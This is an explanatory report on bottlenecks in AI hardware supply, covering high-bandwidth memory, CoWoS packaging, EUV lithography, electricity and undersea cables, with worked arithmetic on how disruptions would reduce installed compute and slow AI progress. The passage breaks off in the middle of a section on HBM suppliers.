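# Single points of failure in AI hardware supply: memory, chipmaking equipment, electricity and undersea cables

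## How AI hardware is made, powered and connected

An AI accelerator is a processor, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, built for the arithmetic of AI models. Companies train and run large models on thousands of accelerators at a time, in data centres that draw power from the electricity grid and exchange data with users over fibre-optic cable. Many specialised industries help make the hardware, and at some steps only one to three firms in the world can do the work.

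A single point of failure is an input, firm or place whose loss stops output because no substitute is ready in time. AI hardware has four main candidates: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside an accelerator's processor to feed it data quickly; the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon; reliable electricity; and the undersea cables that carry data between continents. Market share alone does not determine whether an input qualifies, and Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds the cost of switching suppliers, how long customers take to approve a new one, the stocks on hand and how long it takes to build new capacity.

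### From design to finished accelerator

An accelerator begins as a design, and most of the leading designers are American. Nvidia is by far the largest. AMD competes with it directly, and Broadcom helps other companies develop their own chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators for their own data centres, as Huawei and Alibaba do in China. All of them depend on specialised design software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS. Designers work from a kit of specifications for one factory's manufacturing process, so they cannot send the same files to a different factory if the first one stops production.

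The factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, both Japanese, are major suppliers. The fab then builds up the circuits in layers. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask (the step called lithography), develops the exposed pattern and etches away the material underneath, and it repeats these steps for each layer. For the finest patterns, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. A fab also needs machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and it can't make chips with an EUV machine without them. These come chiefly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

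Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates most of the world's advanced processors. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the main alternatives. Fabrication is slow because chips are built one layer at a time. According to the trade association ECIA, each layer takes 1 to 1.5 days on average, and a 5-nanometre chip can have about 100 layers, or 100 to 150 days of work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the time at about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and longer for the newer 3-nanometre process, in which each wafer goes through an EUV machine 30 to 35 times.

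The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different factories, on a separate timetable. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Micron puts 12 to 16 layers of memory into one stack, and that Nvidia's Rubin accelerator can carry up to 288 gigabytes of HBM. *Five Fun HBM Facts* (mkwsemiconductors) explains that the memory maker or its contractor stacks, packages and tests the HBM before shipping it as a finished unit. Some diagrams wrongly show the stacking as part of the accelerator's final assembly.

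Advanced packaging mounts the processor and memory together as one component. TSMC's version, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the connections between them. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States are also large packaging firms, but TSMC is far ahead of them in this kind of packaging.

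Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the finished processor wafer enters the process 8 to 14 weeks before an accelerator is sold, and the HBM 8 to 16 weeks before. Packaging starts 6 to 10 weeks before the sale. These periods overlap, since the memory and the processor are produced at the same time, so they can't be added together to get the total. Making an accelerator from a blank wafer takes roughly five to eight months, counting the fab's three to five months and the 8 to 14 weeks that follow. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the processor's fabrication to 16 weeks before shipment, compared with its central estimate of 10 weeks for the finished wafer in the first analysis. Part of that difference may come from the choice of starting point, and all of these figures are approximate.

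### From server to user

Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and Wistron are the largest. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell complete systems under their own brands. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes a supply network that extends beyond Asia and the United States to countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. Assembly and testing usually take weeks. The racks also need switches, optical connections and cooling, and Marciniak notes that a shortage of any of these can delay usable computing capacity even after the accelerators have arrived.

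The buyers are mostly cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest in the world, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have strong positions in China. A big data centre commonly takes one to three years to build, but expanding the grid can take longer. In the United States, a new power plant now waits about five years for permission to connect, Akimitsu reports, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. A country may have enough electricity overall but lack the lines and substations to deliver it to a data centre.

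Earlier in the chain, fabs also need an uninterrupted supply of electricity. Taiwan and South Korea, where much of the chipmaking happens, import the gas for their power stations by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid.

The last link is the network, which carries requests and answers over land cables within a continent and almost entirely over undersea cables between continents, usually in well under a tenth of a second each way. Telecoms consortia own many of the undersea cables, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have also become large owners. A handful of firms make and lay most of the long undersea cables: SubCom in the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks in France, NEC in Japan and HMN Tech in China.

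### New accelerators, installed compute and access

Losing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stops factories from finishing new accelerators, while losing an undersea cable leaves all existing accelerators running but cuts some people off from them. A shock channel is the route by which a disruption of one input reaches AI computing power, and following it requires separating three quantities.

Installed compute is the stock of accelerators already running in data centres, and new accelerators are the flow that adds to it each quarter. Access is the ability of users to reach that stock and get answers back. Suppose data centres hold ten million accelerators and factories ship another million each quarter. If shipments stop for three months, the ten million keep working, apart from the few that wear out, and the world ends the quarter with about 9 percent fewer accelerators than the eleven million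 it would have had. Existing services need not go down. If the power fails at data centres that hold a tenth of the stock, a million accelerators stop the same day and can restart when the power returns.

An accelerator adds no computing capacity until it is installed. Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. They were probably intended for sale to Chinese customers once exports were approved.

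Losing the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would mainly affect the production of new accelerators. The packaging line would have no HBM to join to the processors, though accelerators already on the line would continue to ship for around eight weeks. Accelerators in data centres would keep running because their memory is already installed.

Lithography also affects the flow, but much later. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, a fab that already owned some could keep printing chips but would at first lose the ability to expand. Losing spare parts or service engineers would be more serious, because the existing machines need both, and output would fall as they broke down.

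Electricity problems can disrupt AI hardware at both data centres and fabs. At a data centre, a power failure takes installed compute out of use at once unless backup supply covers the gap, and a slow grid connection leaves new accelerators idle. At a fab, a power failure reduces the flow of new chips. Power problems at fabs can also produce a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several suppliers or inputs that look independent. For example, Samsung and SK Hynix both depend heavily on South Korea's power supply, so a severe loss of fuel there could disrupt both, even though they are rivals with separate factories and a buyer might reasonably treat each as a backup for the other.

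Undersea cables mainly affect access. When one breaks, the data centres on either side keep running, but users who depend on that route get slower service or none. Users can also lose access because of how cloud companies divide scarce capacity between their own services and their customers. Marciniak treats control over this allocation as a bottleneck separate from who owns the chips.

### Shortage and disruption

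Both shortages and disruptions have occurred in 2026. In a shortage, demand exceeds supply even though supply is still growing, while a disruption is a fall in supply. People often confuse the two because customers see similar effects in both cases, including high prices, long waits and rationing.

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company's third-quarter revenue was a record, 32 percent higher than in the second quarter, but this is weak evidence about output because prices have risen so much. Investment is a better indicator, and SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity this year, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025.

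Packaging gives a cleaner example, because analysts count its capacity in wafers rather than money. TSMC does not publish the number. The outside estimates that Epoch AI collects run as follows:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

That is roughly a sevenfold rise in three years, but CoWoS was still in short supply in September 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest accelerator designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers, so packaging and memory held production back. The shortage has since spread to TSMC's most advanced wafers, which Chen also lists as scarce.

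Building new factories is a slow way to relieve a chip shortage. The US industry association SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gives 18 to 24 months as the average time to build a fab, and the Canadian think tank CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says it takes at least two years to build and equip one. Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end vary a good deal. The Washington think tank CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts that it could last through at least 2027. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that both companies say it could last for years, though sellers signing long-term contracts have some interest in saying so. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the opposite risk, that the industry will end up with too much capacity.

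The losses of helium and natural gas in 2026 were disruptions because less reached buyers than before. Export controls are harder to classify. They are a disruption for a Chinese company that can no longer buy a given accelerator, even while world production of accelerators rises. A fall in shipments is not a disruption if demand drops while the factories remain in working order. According to Ganglani, the Bank of Korea has warned of such a fall: South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if the big American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending.

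The recovery time of a disruption is the time until supply is restored or replaced. The damage done in the meantime depends on the buffer, which is the stock, spare capacity or backup supply that keeps output going. A shortage reduces buffers because plants are already running at full capacity and customers buy everything they make. A brokerage estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix had less than ten days' worth of memory in stock in the third quarter of 2026 (Kim, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). The brokerage was arguing that both companies' shares were undervalued, so the figure deserves some caution.

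Buyers hold their own stock, and CIGI mentions reports of hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 showed $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that the raw materials for these were mostly HBM. Even if they were all HBM, they were worth no more than $3 billion, or a little over three weeks of global supply based on the previous quarter's HBM sales of about $11 billion. With stocks this small, a serious loss of memory production would affect chip packaging within weeks.

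## How the loss of one input turns into a loss of computing power

An accelerator can't ship with a part missing. If a packaging plant has processors for 1,000 accelerators but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 600, it can finish 600, and the other 400 processors have to wait. Economists call this the fixed-proportions rule, or a Leontief production function after the economist Wassily Leontief, and write it as

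output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

where each x is the amount of an input available and each a is the amount that one unit of output needs. Suppose an accelerator takes one processor, eight stacks of HBM and one place on a packaging line. With 1,000 processors, 4,800 stacks and room to package 900 units, the three ratios are 1,000, 600 and 900, so the plant makes 600 accelerators. More processors would add nothing. More HBM would raise output until it reached 900, and then packaging would be the limit.

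By the same arithmetic, a loss can be harmless. The packaging line in this example could lose a third of its capacity without reducing output, because HBM already limits output to 600. The limiting input also changes over time. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) describes how demand for AI chips first strained chip factories and packaging lines, and the constraint then moved to memory within two to three years.

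### Buffers and recovery time

When deliveries fall, a plant's stock of parts covers the gap for B/d months, where B is the stock and d is the monthly shortfall, both measured by the number of accelerators the parts would make. Output falls only if the recovery time, T months, is longer than B/d, and the total loss is then dT − B accelerators.

Suppose installed compute is 100 units and shipments add 8 units a month, so that it would normally reach 148 after six months. If the supply of HBM halves for those six months and the packaging plants have one month's use in stock, the shortfall is 4 units a month, or 24 in all. The stock covers 8 of those units and lasts two months, because the plants need it for only half of their production. Shipments then fall to 4 a month, and installed compute ends at 132, about 11 percent below the 148 expected without the disruption. If HBM supply had recovered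 within two months, no compute would have been lost.

A halt in deliveries of new lithography machines reduces computing power much more slowly, because at first it affects only the planned expansion. Suppose machines due now would have raised shipments from 8 to 10 units a month starting in the thirteenth month, but they arrive six months late. The delay has no effect on installed compute for a year. Then the factories ship 8 units a month instead of 10 for six months, a loss of 12 units.

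If data centres holding a quarter of installed compute lose power for three days and have no backup, 25 of every 100 units of compute stop immediately and come back after the outage.

The table compares the three cases, assuming that the factories never make up lost production. Every row includes the planned rise to 10 units a month.

| Disruption | Day 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
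| None | 100 | 148 | 196 | 256 |
| HBM supply halves for six months | 100 | 132 | 180 | 240 |
| Lithography machines arrive six months late | 100 | 148 | 196 | 244 |
| Power cut to a quarter of data centres for three days | 75 | 148 | 196 | 256 |

The power cut causes the smallest loss of computing, although it looks the most dramatic. Losing 25 units for three days means losing 2.5 unit-months of computing. The HBM loss reaches 32 unit-months by the end of the sixth month and grows by another 16 every month after that until the factories catch up. To catch up, they need spare capacity, which is scarce during a shortage.

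Real shocks also take effect later than in this example, because accelerators already on the packaging line would keep shipping for about eight weeks. Delays further up the supply chain are harder to see because most companies understand the risks only at their direct suppliers, according to a survey that Hur and Samtani cite. Hur and Samtani trained a forecasting model on a network of 15,186 companies. For 116 chip firms, the model predicted changes in profitability better than rival methods did, and its advantage was larger when forecasting two quarters ahead than one. They consider this consistent with shocks taking time to move through the supply chain, though the experiments are preliminary and the test period covers only six quarters.

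### The example at current growth rates

Because shipments have been growing fast, losing a month of them now means losing more computing power than before. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI, which publishes You's analysis, puts the 2023 rate at roughly 6 times a year. It also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

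The total stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the stock was equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together need over 10 gigawatts of power.

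The growth rate depends on what the accelerators are doing. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the year to the second quarter of 2026 and the 90 percent range for agentic inference as 4.2 to 5.1 times. The agentic measure takes into account the size and speed of an accelerator's memory, so newer accelerators score far higher on it. However, it describes potential capacity, and in a check with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half of the calculated throughput.

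The following results are for the HBM example at these rates, again with supply at half its planned level for six months and enough stock for one month's use.

| Yearly growth of installed compute | Planned level after six months | Level after the HBM loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 161 | 139 | 14% |
| 3.3 times | 182 | 151 | 17% |
| 4.6 times | 214 | 171 | 20% |

In all three rows, the disruption sets installed compute back by a little under two months. The percentage loss is larger where growth is faster, because faster growth adds proportionally more compute in that time.

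The gap would shrink if factories returned to their original production plans. If installed compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the missing units would amount to about 5 percent of it a year after the disruption ended. But if the disruption also delayed factory expansion by two months, installed compute would stay about 14 percent below plan for as long as that growth continued.

Users' idle accelerators could serve as a buffer, but there are probably few of them. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them.

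### Concentration and its limits as a measure

The size of a supply loss depends on how much of the market one failure can take out. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which US competition authorities use to assess mergers:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is a supplier's share of the market as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. HBM scores 4,174. Market shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent, for instance, give 3,249 + 484 + 441, which is exactly that figure.

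| Input or service | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Silicon metal | 87% (China) | 7,590 | 1.3 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
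| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

US agencies treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu's figures are lower bounds where a source groups small suppliers together, because the calculation leaves out the squares of those suppliers' shares.

If exactly one supplier fails, and each supplier's chance of being the one is proportional to its market share, the expected loss of supply is the index divided by 10,000, or about 42 percent for HBM. This assumes that suppliers fail separately, but a fuel shortage in South Korea could disrupt Samsung and SK Hynix at the same time.

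For gallium and silicon metal, the shares are for countries rather than companies. An export ban could remove 99 percent of the world's gallium, but a fire at one Chinese refinery would not. Akimitsu's ranking therefore puts two different risks, company shutdowns and government export bans, on the same scale.

The index also omits buffers and recovery times, so a market with a year's stock can have the same score as one with a week's. Gallium and EUV machines score almost the same, but gallium has a potential extra source of supply, while buyers of EUV machines have no comparable fallback. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times today's gallium output if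 plants had the equipment to extract it. Installing that equipment takes time and money.

### Why a cheap input can matter

Akimitsu adds a second measure, the cost share. If p is the price of an input, x the quantity that one unit of a product needs and C the total cost of that unit, the input's cost share is

θ = px/C

and a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by θ percent. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost and its price rises tenfold, the chip becomes about 0.9 percent more expensive, which a chipmaker could easily absorb. If the input is unavailable, though, the chipmaker can't make the chip at any price. Akimitsu concludes that the minerals in AI hardware threaten production through their absence and hardly at all through their price. Helium, another cheap input that chip factories need, fits the same description.

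The argument's arithmetic is sound, but a small cost share also protects the buyer. When a cheap input runs short, accelerator makers can pay many times the usual price and outbid buyers who earn less from each kilogram. The AI industry may therefore get all the gallium it needs even when the world as a whole has less. China began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and Akimitsu reports that the price outside China then rose sharply. One would expect such a rise if some gallium was still available to those willing to pay. Outbidding other buyers doesn't work when there is nothing left to buy or when a government blocks sales to a particular customer.

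Akimitsu is less convincing in extending the conclusion to all AI inputs. Memory is expensive, and Hur and Samtani cite a forecast that its price would rise by 50 percent in one quarter. If memory made up 30 percent of an accelerator's cost, that rise would add 15 percent to the cost. Electricity falls in between because it is the largest operating cost of running a model but a small part of the total cost once the hardware is included.

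### How strict the rule is

Economists have long disagreed about how much the loss of one input damages an economy. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity changes total output by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. By the same reasoning, losing 30 percent of an input that accounts for 1 percent of costs should reduce output by about 0.3 percent. Under the fixed-proportions rule, which assumes that other inputs can't replace the missing one, the same loss reduces output by 30 percent.

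Hulten's theorem holds for small changes. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi studied large changes when inputs are complements, meaning that one is of little use without the other. As a complement becomes scarce, its price and its share of spending rise steeply, and each further unit lost reduces output more than the last. A better approximation therefore averages the input's share before and after the shock. In the oil crises of the 1970s, oil rose from about 1.8 to 7.6 percent of world output. Multiplying a supply shock of 13 percent by the initial share gives a loss of 0.23 percent of output, while using the average share of 4.7 percent gives 0.61 percent.

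The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with others. At zero the fixed-proportions rule holds exactly. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

output = [θx^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the fraction of the input still available, θ is its normal cost share, and all other inputs stay the same. For an input with a cost share of 1 percent that loses 30 percent of its supply, the formula gives these results:

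| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 30% |
| 0.04 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

Most of the difference arises between 0 and 0.1, where the elasticity is hardest to measure. Two people who agree that an input is very hard to replace could still disagree about whether losing it would cause a disaster or a mild recession.

Germany had this argument in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. That March, *What If?*, by Rüdiger Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, estimated that immediately ending Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP. Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed such calculations, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that an embargo could destroy the whole economy. The government decided against one, but Russia cut its gas deliveries over the summer and shut the main pipeline at the end of August.

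Germany's output shrank only slightly over the following winter. *The Power of Substitution* (Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, 2023) found that the country had cut its gas use by about a fifth. Factories switched fuels, and chemical firms imported ammonia instead of making it from gas. The economists' estimate was far more accurate than the warnings, but Germany never faced the exact scenario they had modelled, because the cut-off came in stages, other countries supplied more gas, and the winter was mild.

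A country short of gas can give up the least valuable of its thousands of uses first, but HBM has few uses, and an accelerator designed for it can't use any other memory. So the fixed-proportions rule describes a packaging plant well over a few months. It describes the AI industry less well, because companies can keep old accelerators running, move work to chips with ordinary memory or serve smaller models. Over several years they can also redesign the hardware.

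### What disasters did to customers

Researchers have used natural disasters to measure how far such losses spread. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat used data on listed American companies from 1978 to 2013. They compared the sales of companies whose suppliers were in counties hit by major disasters with the sales of similar companies whose suppliers had escaped. Disasters strike regardless of a customer's business prospects, so a later difference in sales probably comes from the lost supplies.

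The customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and for each dollar of sales a supplier lost, its customers lost about $2.40 in sales. The damage was concentrated among customers whose suppliers made specialised products, as measured, for example, by the suppliers' research spending and patents. HBM and lithography machines are extreme cases.

The $2.40 figure is higher than expected if inputs were easy to substitute, but lower than expected if they had to be used in strictly fixed proportions. With fixed proportions, if a part makes up 5 percent of a product's price, $1 of missing parts should hold up $20 of sales. Most of the customers evidently had stock, other suppliers or some way to adapt.

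*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei and colleagues, 2021) traces the effects of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan through a database of links between Japanese companies. Sales growth fell by roughly 3 to 4 percentage points at companies that bought directly from firms in the disaster area. Companies that supplied firms in the disaster area also lost sales, as did companies two or more links away. The disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by an estimated 0.47 percentage points in the following year, although the worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of the country's output.

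Both studies cover ordinary industries, where the typical supplier has competitors. They probably understate the effect on AI hardware if a sole supplier stopped, and overstate it for inputs that several firms can make.

### What less compute would mean for AI progress

A loss of computing power need not slow AI progress in proportion, since better algorithms can achieve the same results with less computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, well below many outside estimates. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

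Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before further training. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models that scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can produce large gains of this kind without changing the loss. But it also needs computing power, so models with the same loss may have used different amounts of compute.

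Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two sources of progress. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale and fitted the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F the number of operations used in training and b the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families that Meta had trained, since the models in each family share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty is very large, with estimates from 1 to 50 times.

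Overall frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. The central estimate implies that it would still rise by 0.3 units a year if training compute were frozen, a little over half as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a somewhat higher guess of 60 to 80 percent for the share of progress that comes from algorithms.

In the HBM example, if training compute fell by the same 14 percent as installed compute, capability would be roughly 0.025 units lower than planned (0.168 × ln(161/139)). At 0.55 units a year, that is a delay of about two and a half weeks, much shorter than the two-month delay in installed compute.

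The estimate's weakest point is its assumption that algorithms would improve at the same pace even with less compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. With 14 percent less compute, software progress would run about 6.5 percent slower. If the gap lasted a year, this would add nearly two weeks to the delay. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the sharp improvement in the company's pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute.

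Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10 percent of the compute in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A developer confined to smaller runs would lose part of that gain. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this effect and assumed that algorithms help equally at every scale.

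*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most pessimistic view of a long disruption. It studies the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth of this task length is proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast for several years, AI agents would improve half as fast. The model assumes that AI systems will not speed up research on algorithms enough to make up for missing hardware. AI already does a growing share of that research, so a long disruption may slow AI progress less than the model implies.

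A worldwide loss would also fall unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and that most AI compute probably goes to work other than frontier AI. A leading developer with enough money could outbid other users for rented capacity and keep its largest training runs going. Its customers and smaller companies would then bear more of the shortage, through higher prices and tighter limits on use.

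## High-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, the accelerator can read them 40 times a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second however fast the processor is. When the accelerator serves many users together, each reading of the weights produces a token for every user, but it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, called the KV cache. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that memory speed therefore limits most of this work more than processor speed does.

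High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because it has a very wide connection to the processor beside it. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026, connects through more than 1,000 wires, too many for an ordinary circuit board. The next generation, HBM4, goes into Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Both generations are made of DRAM, the short-term memory in computers and phones, so HBM competes for factory space with the memory made for those devices.

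### From memory wafer to finished stack

A DRAM factory first prints memory circuits on a wafer. It then etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry signals and power between layers. The factory glues the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back away until only a few hundredths of a millimetre remain and the copper shows, and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. Finally, it cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Ordinary DRAM doesn't need most of these steps. Patel and colleagues identify the machines for making TSVs as the main bottleneck when a company converts an ordinary memory line to HBM.

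The manufacturer then stacks eight, 12 or 16 memory dies on a base die, a logic chip that passes signals between the stack and the processor. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press and heat each layer in turn. SK Hynix melts the solder joints of many stacks at once, then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is quicker, and the finished stacks shed heat better.

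The memory maker tests its stacks, then sends samples to the accelerator maker, which qualifies them by checking that they run at the required speed without overheating. Nvidia first asked for a total memory speed of 13 terabytes a second for Rubin and later raised its target to 22. Samsung had to rework its design to reach the higher speed, according to Blocks & Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Nvidia, Vera Rubin GPU'lar için beklentileri düşürdü* describes reports that Nvidia relaxed the speed requirement because insisting on it might have left it short of HBM4. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all three suppliers had qualified and were in production (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*).

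### Why HBM uses so much silicon

One bad bond can ruin a whole stack, so the losses multiply. If each bond succeeds with probability p and a stack has n bonds, the share of good stacks is

yield = pⁿ

If each layer has a 99 percent chance of being stacked successfully, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks work, 89 percent of 12-layer stacks and 85 percent of 16-layer stacks. If that chance drops to 98 percent, only 78 percent of 12-layer stacks work. Real stacks do worse because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over many. Patel and colleagues think even more yield is lost earlier, in making the dies, because the vias have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack.

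Patel and colleagues cite data from large cloud companies in which HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failure. A long loss of HBM supply would therefore also slowly reduce installed compute, because data centres would run out of replacements for broken accelerators.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in December 2025 that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary memory. Part of the difference comes from the vias, which take up room on the die. SK Hynix's older DDR4 memory holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 only 0.16, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times as much area per gigabit. Lower yields increase the difference. If 70 percent of HBM and 95 percent of ordinary memory is usable, the ratio rises to about 2.5. The rest could come from comparing different generations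 of memory, or from HBM yields below 70 percent.

A company that moves 30,000 wafers a month from ordinary memory to HBM gets only as much memory from them as 10,000 of those wafers provided before. Phone and laptop makers can therefore run short of memory even though no factory has closed.

### Three suppliers, mostly in one country

SK Hynix still leads in HBM, but Samsung has caught up quickly. The HBM shares below are from Macquarie, as reported by Asia Financial, and from Counterpoint, as reported in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The figures for all DRAM are from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

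| Company | HBM, 2025 | HBM revenue, second quarter 2026 | All DRAM revenue, third quarter 2026 | Main HBM locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 61% | 50% | 29% | South Korea |
| Samsung | 19% | 33% | 38% | South Korea |
| Micron | 20% | 18% | 21% | Taiwan and Japan |

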